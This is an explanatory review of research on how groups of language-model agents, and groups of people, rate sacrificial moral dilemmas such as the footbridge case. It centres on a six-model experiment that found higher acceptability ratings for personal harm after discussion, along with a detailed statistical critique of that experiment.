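# The shift toward utilitarian verdicts when groups of language models discuss moral dilemmas

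## Moral dilemmas as a test, and how single models answer them

Large language models increasingly work in groups, in which several copies of a model exchange messages about a task before giving an answer. Such a group can reach moral judgments that differ from those of a single copy. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) found that six models rated directly harming one person for the good of many as more acceptable after a discussion than when answering alone. They called this increase the "Utilitarian Boost"; a more neutral name is the *utilitarian shift*. Psychologists had already observed a similar shift in human groups, also using sacrificial moral dilemmas.

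### The switch and the footbridge

In the best-known sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. In one version, a bystander can use a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the bystander stands on a footbridge beside a heavy man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him onto the rails. In both versions, acting kills one person and saves five.

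A *utilitarian verdict* is a judgment that the act is acceptable because it produces the best total outcome, even though it harms someone. A *deontological verdict* follows a moral rule, here the rule against killing, even if the outcome is worse. The names come from utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise everyone's well-being, and deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results.

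*A moral Turing test* summarises earlier studies in which people were less willing to sacrifice the one person by pushing them than by pulling a switch, even though the number of deaths is the same. Psychologists therefore sort dilemmas into *personal* ones, in which the harm is direct and hands-on, and *impersonal* ones, in which it is indirect.

One common explanation of the gap is that the thought of shoving a man to his death repels people in a way that pulling a lever does not. Another is that the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect. The footbridge version changes both things, so the gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Separating the two kinds of dilemma still matters for research on groups, because a discussion might change verdicts on pushing but not on the switch, and an average over both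 would hide the difference.

*A moral Turing test* also found the gap in two early OpenAI models. A model has no body, so the gap in its answers presumably comes from the human writing it learned from and from later training.

### What a rating records

Many experiments ask for an *acceptability rating* from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. A graded scale registers shifts that a yes/no question would miss, but it also makes averages easy to misread. A rise from 2 to 3 is a shift toward the utilitarian verdict, yet at 3 the model still disapproves of the act. The step from 2 to 3 also may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6.

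Approving of an act is different from choosing to do it. A person can think it permissible to push the man but be unable to do it, or push him in a panic and later think it was wrong. A rating also usually covers only one option. A model could rate both pushing the man and letting the five die at 3, and someone who saw only the first rating wouldn't know the two were tied.

Approving of a sacrifice also does not amount to believing in utilitarianism, which involves much more than accepting such sacrifices. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire published in 2018 by the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues, separates two components of utilitarian thinking. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its nine statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7 by how much they agree.

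- *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm someone as a means to a better outcome. One of its four statements holds that torturing an innocent person is permissible if this is necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.
- *Impartial beneficence* is equal concern for everyone's welfare, strangers included. One of its five statements holds that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure, since one healthy kidney is enough to live on.

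Someone who accepts the torture but wouldn't donate a kidney will probably approve of pushing the man off the bridge, but is not fully utilitarian. Someone with the opposite answers would give a lot to strangers but wouldn't push him. So when a group of models rates pushing him as more acceptable than a single model does, the change could reflect more concern for the five, a weaker rule against killing the one, or something that has little to do with either.

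### How models hold a discussion

An *agent* in these experiments is a separate series of calls to a model. A program sends the model the dilemma, some instructions and the transcript so far, adds the model's reply to the transcript, and then calls the next agent. Copies of one model have identical parameters, but their replies differ because the model picks its words with some randomness and each agent has a different place in the conversation.

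In the *group condition*, Keshmirian and colleagues had two or three agents discuss a dilemma for six rounds. In each round, every agent had to build on the conversation, reconsider its position if that seemed warranted, and end with a rating. After the last round, each agent wrote a *private reflection* for itself, with a final rating and an argument. In the *solo condition*, one model judged the dilemma without discussion. Late in a discussion, an agent's input therefore includes several pages of argument and several earlier ratings that the solo model does not receive.

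### Single models and instrumental harm

Marraffini and colleagues gave the Oxford scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024. Because models are sensitive to how a scale is laid out, they used six versions of the instructions, some with the numbers or labels reversed, and repeated each question ten times, for a total of 540 answers per model. They compared the models' averages with those of 282 lay people in Kahane's original research.

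| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence, a combination that matches neither lay people nor any school of philosophers in Kahane's data. Their results support the claim about harm better than the claim about beneficence. Eleven models gave consistent answers on instrumental harm, and nine of them scored significantly below lay people; only Yi 6B scored above. The models that scored high on impartial beneficence were mostly small. GPT-4 matched the lay average, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell below it.

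Each model's average on instrumental harm comes from 240 answers to only four statements, so the p-values are very small largely because the models answered the same statements many times. To check the result, Marraffini and colleagues had GPT-4 draft new statements, kept 90 after three experts reviewed them, and gave these to nine of the models. The averages stayed close to the original ones.

These models are old now, but their answers are a useful baseline. A typical chatbot of that period, answering alone, rated harm for the greater good well below the neutral point, leaving a lot of room for ratings to rise in a group.

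### Reasons before and after the answer

A model that rejects torture in a questionnaire may still count lives when a case forces it to. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short cases in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two parties. The parties varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The model reasoned before choosing in half of the runs and explained its choice afterward in the rest.

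Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the judge and sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist (about outcomes, such as saving the most lives) and eight were deontological (about rules and duties, such as treating all people equally). From these labels, Samway and colleagues computed a score that runs from −1 for purely deontological reasons to +1 for purely consequentialist ones. Reasons the judge ranked first got full weight, those ranked second got half, and those ranked third got a third.

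Reasoning written before the choice averaged 0.05, close to an even mix of deontological and utilitarian reasons, while explanations written after it averaged 0.23, which is more utilitarian. Yet models that reasoned first saved the larger group more often, in 79% of the cases with unequal groups, against 64% for models that explained afterward. More deontological language therefore went together with more utilitarian choices. Appeals to the equal value of every life help explain this, because models that made them often also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues classify this reason as deontological, but it also supports saving more people, since five lives count for more than one if all lives count equally.

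Samway and colleagues suspect that a model that has to answer immediately falls back on learned associations, for instance between doctors and social worth, and then writes an outcome-based justification for a choice it has already made. Reasons written before a choice predicted it better than reasons written afterwards, which fits this guess but doesn't prove it. They admit that their labels for the reasons are rough, since protecting the vulnerable can be a duty or a way to reduce suffering. Researchers who study groups of models should therefore not infer a verdict from the moral vocabulary in a transcript.

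Training a model to reason at length before answering had a clearer effect. In all six pairs that Samway and colleagues compared, the reasoning model saved the larger group more often than its ordinary counterpart. QwQ 32B, for example, did so in 93% of cases, compared with 77% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Keshmirian and colleagues included both models among the six in their group experiment.

This is consistent with the low scores for instrumental harm. The car cases resemble the switch case much more than the footbridge case, because someone dies whatever the model answers and no one's death is the means of saving the others.

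### The pull toward inaction and toward "no"

In both trolley versions, the utilitarian option is to act and the deontological option is to do nothing, so a model that leans toward inaction will look as if it follows moral rules. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found such a lean in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so respect for rules cannot explain the whole lean. Researchers can also separate a preference for inaction from respect for rules statistically, with the CNI model used in studies of human groups.

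The second bias, which has no human counterpart, is that models tended to answer "no" even when a change of wording reversed what "no" meant. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on it. The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4o was an exception. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar lean toward "no" on other tasks, whether the word signals agreement or disagreement.

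Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. According to Dolan, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them strongly, while the raw version and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This evidence is suggestive and comes from a single family of models.

Newer models still lean toward inaction, but less than some small ones do. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 dilemmas in paired versions. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether you will tell him to do it, and the second asks whether you will stop him when he is about to do it. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead in the second, so the answers show a preference for not intervening rather than a view about what should happen to the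 deer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions in 18% of pairs, Grok 4.3 in 12% and GLM-4.6 in 25%, compared with 55% for the small Gemma 3 12B. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to provoke the bias; in a random sample from their full pool, the newer models' rates were roughly half as high or lower.

Deliberation changed these rates, but the direction depended on the kind of deliberation. Across eight models, asking for step-by-step reasoning before an answer cut double refusals from 30% to 14% but raised double "yes" answers from 6% to 14%. Asking a model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and answer again raised double refusals to 40%. A group discussion includes both reasoning before answers and criticism of earlier answers, so its effect is hard to predict from these results.

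*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 established dilemmas, with about 1.35 million calls. The models gave graded ratings of both courses of action, and the difference between the ratings was taken as the model's stance, from −1 (for the moral rule) to +1 (for the greater good). Every model's stances spread across the whole range depending on the dilemma, so none was simply utilitarian or deontological.

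Graded ratings were also much steadier than yes/no answers. Changing the scale, its direction or its wording moved a model's stance by 0.10 to 0.21 on average. Huang scored bias in yes/no answers on a scale where 0 means that phrasing has no effect and −1 means that the model always answers "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning off, scored −0.91. Most of that bias was toward the word "no" itself, and the rest was toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero on the same measure, but when the neutral labels A and B replaced yes and no, it strongly favored affirming whatever the question proposed.

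Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" can change models' moral answers. Such biases vary with the conditions, so they may not cancel out when researchers put the same question to a solo model and to a group. Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes/no bias, for example, shrank by 0.70 when reasoning was switched on, which in a yes/no experiment could be mistaken for a change of moral view. A 1 to 7 rating makes that mistake less likely, though Huang's figures suggest it is still possible.

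## The 2025 experiment on six models

The main evidence that discussion changes models' moral ratings comes from one experiment, in which Keshmirian and colleagues ran six models alone and in groups on the same dilemmas. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only closed model. The other five, whose weights are public, were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ ("B" stands for billions of parameters). Qwen3 and QwQ are reasoning models. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones.

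Keshmirian and colleagues published a first version in July 2025 and a revised one in October, for the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The revision changed some estimates and added tests of self-debate and of mixed groups. They also weakened their claim about causes. In July they named two mechanisms, weaker sensitivity to norms and greater impartiality, but in the final abstract they offer these only as examples of the "diverse profiles" they found.

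### Dilemmas and prompts

The dilemmas come from a set that the psychologist Joshua Greene developed for research on people. Keshmirian and colleagues illustrate personal and impersonal dilemmas with a doctor who knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to stop the patient. The doctor considers poisoning the patient in the personal version, and pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life in the impersonal version.

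This pair is a better-controlled comparison than the switch and the footbridge, because only the directness of the harm changes. In both versions, the patient's death is the means of protecting the others. Greene's original set was not made up of matched pairs like this, so a difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas as a whole could also come from other features of the stories.

In the solo condition, the model read the scenario and the scale, wrote a detailed private argument about how acceptable the decision was, and then gave a rating. Because the solo model also had to reason before answering, the experiment does not compare a snap judgment with a considered one.

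The group prompt invited each agent to reconsider its position, but it also set the goal of reaching a consensus on how acceptable the decision was. The prompt for the private reflection repeated the whole transcript, reminded the agent of that goal, and told it to assume that the others would not see its answer.

These instructions do not favor sacrificing anyone. A group seeking consensus can settle on a low rating as easily as a high one, so the goal of consensus cannot by itself explain why ratings rose. But besides the presence of other agents, the group condition included a goal of agreement, an invitation to change one's mind, a long transcript and a series of earlier ratings, all of which the other condition lacked. The basic comparison measures the combined effect of these differences.

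The private reflection is meant to distinguish persuasion from conformity. A person who agreed only to avoid conflict can return to their own view in private. The test is weaker for a model because its prompt still contains its earlier concessions, and a model tends to stay consistent with the text it is continuing. A high private rating shows that the shift outlasts the discussion, but it is weak evidence that the model was persuaded.

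The team ran each trial three times, although it reports presenting each dilemma ten times in its separate analysis of solo ratings. It ran GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how random the choice of words is) and the open models at their default settings. Across all the questionnaires in the July version, the team collected 51,090 ratings. It threw out 289 that were not numbers or fell outside the scale, and rounded 1,258 fractional ratings, such as 3.5, to whole numbers. These corrections affect too few ratings to matter much.

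### What the regression measures

Keshmirian and colleagues compared the group and solo ratings with a cumulative regression, which needs only the order of the ratings. They used this instead of subtracting one average from the other because the steps on the scale may differ in size.

A scale from 1 to 7 has six places where one can cut it in two: between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on. For each cut, the regression looks at the odds that a rating lands above it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance corresponds to odds of 30/70, or 0.43. Written for a cut just above rating *k*, the model is:

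log odds of a rating above *k* = β × Group + baseline of the dilemma + drift of the dilemma × Repetition − threshold *k*

"Group" is 0 for a solo rating and 1 for a group rating. The baseline accounts for some dilemmas getting higher ratings than others in either condition, and the drift allows a dilemma's ratings to rise or fall from one repetition to the next. The threshold is a separate constant for each cut. The effect of being in a group is β.

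β is on a logarithmic scale, so *e* raised to the power of β is the odds ratio, the factor by which the group condition multiplies the odds. Across all the sacrificial dilemmas, personal and impersonal, β was 0.31, an odds ratio of about 1.36. If a solo model had a 30% chance of giving a rating of 5 or more, the group condition would raise the odds from 0.43 to 0.58 and the chance to about 37%.

This conversion assumes that a group multiplies the odds by the same factor at every cutoff on the rating scale. Discussion might instead turn many ratings of 1 into 3 but rarely produce a 5. The regression would then average the two effects into one number, and the converted figure for ratings of 5 or more would be too high. All the versions of the regression compared in the appendix make this assumption.

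### Direct and indirect harm

The overall figure of 0.31 combines two kinds of dilemma with sharply different results. Keshmirian and colleagues give the following revised estimates for each; the odds ratios are conversions of these estimates.

| Dilemmas | Groups | Estimate | Standard error | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | Pairs and triads together | 0.635 | 0.044 | 1.89 |
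| Personal | Pairs | 0.736 | 0.035 | 2.09 |
| Personal | Triads | 0.554 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Impersonal | Pairs and triads together | −0.023 | 0.054 | 0.98 |
| Impersonal | Pairs | −0.032 | 0.036 | 0.97 |
| Impersonal | Triads | 0.111 | 0.059 | 1.12 |

On personal dilemmas, a 30% chance of a rating of 5 or more would become about 45%, and a 10% chance would become about 17%. On impersonal dilemmas, the estimated effect is almost exactly zero. The overall estimate of 0.31 is close to the midpoint between the two, so it describes neither type of dilemma well.

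A small sample is not a good explanation for the lack of a significant effect on impersonal dilemmas. If the standard error is correct, the 95% interval for the odds ratio on these dilemmas runs from about 0.88 to about 1.09, which rules out an effect similar to the one on personal dilemmas. The difference between the two estimates, 0.66, is also more than nine times its standard error. Triads did rate impersonal harm slightly higher than solo models, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.239).

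Discussion made the models more willing to approve of acts that save more people only when someone has to do the harm directly, which is where single models and people are usually most reluctant. However, solo models may already give impersonal harm fairly high approval ratings, which would leave those ratings less room to rise.

The July version had the same conclusions but slightly different estimates of 0.594 for personal dilemmas overall, 0.712 for pairs and 0.572 for triads. Its standard errors were 0.082 for pairs and 0.071 for triads, more than twice the revised values. The gap of 0.14 between pairs and triads had a p-value of 0.27, so the team concluded at the time that the two did not differ.

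The revised figures no longer clearly support that conclusion. The gap between pairs and triads has grown to 0.18, which is about four times its standard error by a rough calculation from the new standard errors. Pairs may really shift more than triads, but it seems more likely that the new standard errors are too small. The estimate that combines pairs and triads has a larger standard error than either separate estimate, which is odd because it uses more data, and Keshmirian and colleagues don't explain the change on their conference poster. Either way, adding a third agent did not increase the average shift on personal dilemmas.

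### Differences between the six models

The shift was positive in every model, but its size varied by a factor of almost three. The last two columns convert the estimates in the same way as before.

| Model | Estimate | Standard error | Odds ratio | A 30% chance of 5 or more becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.65 | 0.16 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.23 | 0.16 | 3.4 | 59% |
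| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 0.13 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.68 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 1.8 | 43% |

Keshmirian and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 shifted toward utilitarian verdicts only in groups of three and four, not in pairs. All six models therefore shifted in the larger groups, but only five did in pairs. They describe the experiment as one on pairs and triads, and mention groups of four only in this note.

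The six estimates average 0.94, which is higher than both the overall figure of 0.31 and the figure of 0.635 for personal dilemmas. This may be partly because the per-model figures come from personal dilemmas only, though the table's caption doesn't specify this. Another part of the gap probably arises because the formula for the pooled data has no term for which language model gave a rating. When a regression of this type ignores large differences between sources, its estimate of the effect is pulled toward zero. It is therefore better to compare the models with one another than with the pooled figures.

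The models' solo ratings differed widely on personal dilemmas. QwQ had the highest average, 3.56, and GPT-4.1 had the lowest, 2.66, so all six models disapproved on average when they answered alone. On the regression's scale, the gap between QwQ and GPT-4.1 is 2.13, an odds ratio of about 8.4, which is larger than the group shift of any single model. Replacing GPT-4.1 with QwQ would therefore usually change the verdict on a personal dilemma more than having GPT-4.1 discuss it with copies of itself.

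A model's solo ratings don't predict how far it shifted in groups. GPT-4.1 had the lowest solo ratings and shifted the least, while Gemma had the second-highest and shifted the most, so the differences can't be explained by low-rating models having more room to rise. Training to reason at length doesn't predict the shift either, since Qwen3 and QwQ both had this training but only Qwen3 shifted strongly. The training also had no consistent effect on solo ratings. QwQ's high ratings fit the finding by Samway and colleagues that reasoning models make more utilitarian choices, but Qwen3's solo ratings were almost the same as those of Qwen2.5, which was not trained this way.

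Dividing an estimate on this scale by about 1.8 gives a rough shift in standard deviations, so the 0.635 for personal dilemmas is about a third of a standard deviation. If ratings of a dilemma typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the average rating would rise by about half a point. A model that averaged 3 alone would average about 3.5 in a group and would still disapprove. With the same guess, Gemma's average would rise by about 1.4 points, which could take it past the neutral point. For most of the models, "more utilitarian" probably meant less disapproval of the harm rather than outright approval.

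Outside the personal dilemmas, the effect of group discussion differed between models. The July version includes a separate questionnaire that compares harmful acts with harmful omissions, such as not telling a close friend about a partner's betrayal. On harmful acts, groups of Qwen3 gave higher ratings than solo Qwen3 (1.59), while groups of Qwen2.5 gave lower ratings than solo Qwen2.5 (−1.23). On omissions, groups of GPT-4.1 (−1.92) and Gemma (−1.05) gave lower ratings than the same models did alone.

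The results from this questionnaire may be unreliable. The July figures for Qwen3 and QwQ on harmful acts are identical to the last digit, so one row may be a copying error. The large changes in Qwen2.5 also seem inconsistent with the poster, in which Keshmirian and colleagues describe the same model as largely unaffected by discussion outside personal dilemmas.

### A check by human readers

A model could defend the rule against killing and then give a rating of 6, so Keshmirian and colleagues checked whether the ratings matched the arguments. They recruited 112 Americans online to read a sample of about 1% of the arguments, balanced across models, conditions and types of dilemma. Two readers rated each argument on two scales from 1 to 7, one for how far it supported a utilitarian approach and one for how far it supported a deontological approach.

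The models' ratings correlated with the readers' utilitarian ratings at r = 0.58, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the July breakdown by type, which covers 134 arguments, the correlation was 0.53 for the 42 about personal dilemmas. With so few arguments, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.72.

The models' ratings were not arbitrary. When a model gave a high rating, its argument usually read as more utilitarian. But a correlation of 0.58 means that the readers' judgments account for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. Disagreements between the two readers of each argument lower the correlation, and would do so even if the models' ratings fit their arguments perfectly.

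Keshmirian and colleagues interpret the result as moderately strong alignment with human moral intuitions, which is a stronger claim than the check supports. The readers judged how utilitarian an argument was, not whether they would approve of the act, so a reader horrified by an argument for poisoning the patient could still give it a 7 for utilitarian reasoning. The check also doesn't test the shift itself, which would require comparing the readers' ratings of solo and group arguments.

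Automatic classifiers give some evidence that the tone of the arguments changed along with the ratings. The team used one to label the main emotion in each argument. In the July version, disgust was the main emotion in 39% of solo arguments and 19% of group arguments, while the share of neutral arguments rose from 37% to 51%.

### Ratings that are not independent

The p-values in this experiment are extremely small. The effect on personal dilemmas, for instance, is 14 times its standard error. These figures are calculated as if each rating adds new information once the regression has allowed for the dilemma and the repetition, but ratings from the same conversation are not independent. The agents have read the same transcript, answered one another and tried to agree, so their final ratings will usually be close, and three matching ratings reached this way provide hardly more evidence than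 one. In the paper's sample conversation, the two agents ended on 7 and 6.

The usual remedy is to add a term to the regression that groups ratings from the same conversation. The formula that Keshmirian and colleagues give has no such term. The July appendix compares three formulas, none of which has a term for the conversation or the language model. The first has a baseline for each dilemma, the second adds a drift across repetitions for each dilemma, and the third has a baseline for each dilemma and a general effect for each repetition. The team used the second, which fit best.

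The repetition term can't account for a single conversation that happened to end with high ratings, even though each repetition of a dilemma in one model is one conversation. The reported fit statistics match a formula in which the repetition number is treated as a numeric variable, so the term only lets ratings of a dilemma rise or fall in a straight line from the first run to the last, by the same amount for solo and group ratings and for all six models.

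The regression can understate the standard errors only by a limited amount. If *m* agents share a conversation and their ratings correlate at ρ, the true variance of the group average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the value used in the regression. In the worst case, the agents always agree exactly and ρ is 1, which triples the variance for triads and multiplies the standard error by 1.73. Applying this correction to all ratings, including the solo ratings that don't need it, reduces the effect on personal dilemmas from 14 standard errors to about 8. Five of the models stay above 2.9 standard errors, while GPT-4.1 falls from 3.35 to 1.9, just under the usual threshold of 1.96.

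This limit holds if the regression used only the final private ratings, as the description of the experiment suggests. If it also used ratings from the six rounds, each conversation would contribute many more related ratings, and the correction would have to be larger.

A second gap in the formula is that it gives each dilemma its own baseline but uses the same effect of discussion for all of them. Discussion may raise ratings a lot for some dilemmas and lower them for others. Running the same dilemmas more often makes the estimate for those dilemmas more precise but doesn't show how discussion would affect a new one. If the effect varied between dilemmas with a standard deviation of 1, which is more than the average effect, the standard error with 32 dilemmas (the number in the team's analysis of solo ratings) would be about 0.18 instead of 0.044. The effect on personal dilemmas would still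 be about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

Another way to handle related ratings is to treat each language model as a single observation. The six per-model estimates average 0.94 with a standard error of 0.17, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. Three of the six models belong to the Qwen family and may share tendencies as a result. Averaging those three into one estimate leaves four families with a mean of 0.97 and a standard error of 0.23, for a p-value of about 0.03.

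This result is much weaker than the published p-values, but it is closer to what a sample of six models can support. The rise on personal dilemmas remains after all of these corrections. GPT-4.1's shift and the gap between pairs and triads are the results most likely to disappear in a better analysis.

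## What human groups do with the same dilemmas

In their paper on language models, Keshmirian and colleagues treat the shift toward utilitarian verdicts as established in human groups. Anita Keshmirian, the first author, had found it in two earlier experiments with people, and the model experiment closely resembles them. The wider evidence is mixed, since some psychologists have found the same shift and others have found none or the reverse.

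### Alone, together and alone again

*Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022) reports two experiments in which small groups of Germans judged moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. Keshmirian's doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the same experiments at greater length.

The first took place in a Munich laboratory, with 73 people in 16 groups of four or five. They read 16 stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Eight came from Greene's set, which also supplied the dilemmas for the model experiment. The other eight were closer to ordinary life and didn't require killing anyone. In an example from the thesis, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet because publishing it would sink a trade deal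 worth 10,000 jobs.

In Greene's stories the utilitarian choice is always to act, but in the journalist's story and some of the other new ones it is to do nothing. Mixing the two kinds keeps a simple preference for action from looking like a utilitarian view.

Each participant first rated the acceptability of all 16 decisions alone, on a scale from 1 to 7, with 90 seconds for each. The group then discussed eight of them for three minutes each and agreed on a rating, which every member entered on a tablet. Finally, everyone rated all 16 again in private.

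The agreed ratings averaged 4.25, compared with 3.99 for the members' private ratings before the discussion. On the log-odds scale used for the models, the effect was 0.37, an odds ratio of about 1.45. The models' effect across all sacrificial dilemmas was similar, at 0.31, although the two sets of stories differ. Ratings rose for omissions as well as for actions, so a preference for action can't explain the result. A technical fault lost some of the agreed ratings from the first six groups, but excluding those groups did not change the findings.

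The second private ratings differed from the first by only 0.006 on the same scale, and a Bayesian analysis favored "no difference" by about 16 to 1. Keshmirian concludes that people went along with a verdict without adopting it, which psychologists call normative conformity. The models' ratings, by contrast, stayed higher in the private reflections after the discussion.

A group's agreed rating for a story was higher when most members had leaned toward the utilitarian verdict beforehand. On average, though, the agreed rating was below that of the group's most utilitarian member, which was 4.76.

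The second experiment took place over Zoom because of the pandemic. Seventy people in 15 groups judged eight of the earlier stories, chosen by the size of their effects in the first experiment. The agreed ratings were again higher than the first private ones, at 4.11 compared with 3.87. But the private ratings given after the discussion averaged 4.01, so more than half of the rise remained.

Keshmirian presents this as a second case of a short-lived rise, because the later private ratings did not differ significantly from the first ones. But the later ratings also did not differ significantly from the group's, and that comparison had only a 62% chance of detecting a difference. The averages would be the same if the group had partly persuaded people. The evidence that people return to their own views therefore comes mainly from the first experiment.

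Some of the statistics printed for the second experiment must be wrong. For the comparison between the agreed ratings and the later private ones, the estimate and test statistic are identical to those in the first experiment, and they could not produce the reported p-value of 0.4. The averages and p-values are consistent with each other, so this looks like a copying error.

More seriously, the regression doesn't account for which ratings came from the same discussion, a problem that also affects the model experiment. Every group member entered the agreed rating, so each verdict counted four or five times. By a rough calculation, counting each agreed rating once would reduce the effect from 3.7 standard errors to about 2 in the first experiment, and from 2.4 to about 1.4 in the second. Together the experiments are still evidence of a rise, but much weaker evidence than the published p-values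 suggest.

### Whether lower stress explains the rise

The thesis considers three ways discussion could change a verdict. Earlier studies found that people who refuse to sacrifice someone appear more trustworthy, so members might want to look principled in front of others, which would lower the group's ratings. Alternatively, members might persuade one another with arguments about outcomes, which would raise both the group's ratings and the later private ones. Or being in a group might ease the distress of approving something forbidden, which would raise ratings only while the group was together.

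The results of the first experiment fit the stress explanation best, but Keshmirian acknowledges that the team had registered only the other two hypotheses before collecting data, so the experiment was not a planned test of stress. The second experiment tested stress more directly, with a ten-question anxiety questionnaire after each stage.

Anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private stage (p = 0.027), and lower still after the final private stage (p = 0.038 compared with the group stage). The final private ratings were slightly lower than the group's, but they should have been the highest if feeling calmer made people approve of more harm. Keshmirian attributes the further fall in anxiety to a carry-over from the group stage and leaves open why it did not affect the ratings.

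A simpler explanation may be that people relaxed as the experiment became familiar. No comparison group rated the stories three times without talking to anyone, so the data can't separate the effect of talking to others from the effect of time. The fall in anxiety is evidence that people felt calmer, but not that feeling calmer changed their verdicts.

Feeling close to the others might also make people's verdicts more utilitarian. Keshmirian cites a 2014 study by Brian Lucas and Robert Livingston, *Feeling socially connected increases utilitarian choices in moral dilemmas*. She therefore asked the Zoom participants how lonely, accepted and connected they had felt during the discussions. None of their answers was significantly related to the group's ratings, and the estimate for feeling connected leaned toward less utilitarian verdicts.

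Keshmirian discards the explanation on this basis, but 15 groups are too few to rule it out. The 95% interval for feeling connected ran from −1.88 to 0.11, so the study could have missed effects of very different sizes. She also found that people who thought they had come across as competent or leader-like were not in more utilitarian groups, but the study could have missed an effect there too.

### What discussion adds to the members' own views

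Another experiment with adults, which did not examine stress, found a similar rise. Curşeu, Fodor and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, had 221 students decide on ten dilemmas, first individually and then in 67 groups of two to six. As in the Munich experiment, the groups were more utilitarian than their average member but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian one.

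A group's starting opinions predicted much of its verdict. Groups with more utilitarian members reached more utilitarian verdicts, while groups whose members disagreed more about utilitarian choices reached less utilitarian ones. What Curşeu and colleagues call cognitive dissent by a minority was associated with more utilitarian verdicts, and what they call normative deviance with less utilitarian ones. Pressure from the majority had no significant effect.

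This suggests that the content of a discussion matters, and that groups do more than tally their members' views. But the experiment had no second private stage, so it cannot show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

Keshmirian gives another reason to doubt that arguments produced the Munich result. She argues that changes of mind caused by discussion tend to last, citing a 2021 study by Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda on how people divide resources. In that study, discussion turned people's attention to whoever would end up worst off.

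Giving one person's fate special weight is different from the utilitarian concern, which counts everyone's welfare equally. Discussion can therefore make people pay more attention to outcomes without making them more utilitarian. The two concerns are hard to tell apart in the footbridge dilemma, because someone dies whatever the group decides.

### Separating outcomes, rules and inaction

None of these experiments shows whether approval rose because groups care more about outcomes, care less about rules or are more willing to act at all. Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, introduced a statistical method for telling these apart, the CNI model. It estimates three numbers between 0 and 1:

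- *C* is sensitivity to consequences.
- *N* is sensitivity to moral norms.
- *I* is a general preference for inaction, whatever the consequences and norms.

To estimate them, researchers write four versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting has the better or the worse outcome and whether a norm forbids or requires the act. For example, a police officer could torture a suspect to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. As in the usual sacrificial dilemma, the act breaks a norm but has the better outcome. If the officer only wants to find a stolen painting, the same act breaks the norm and has the worse outcome.

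In the other two versions, a colleague is already torturing the suspect and the officer can intervene, so following the norm means acting. Stopping the torture leads to the better outcome if the colleague is looking for the painting, and the worse outcome if he is looking for the bomb.

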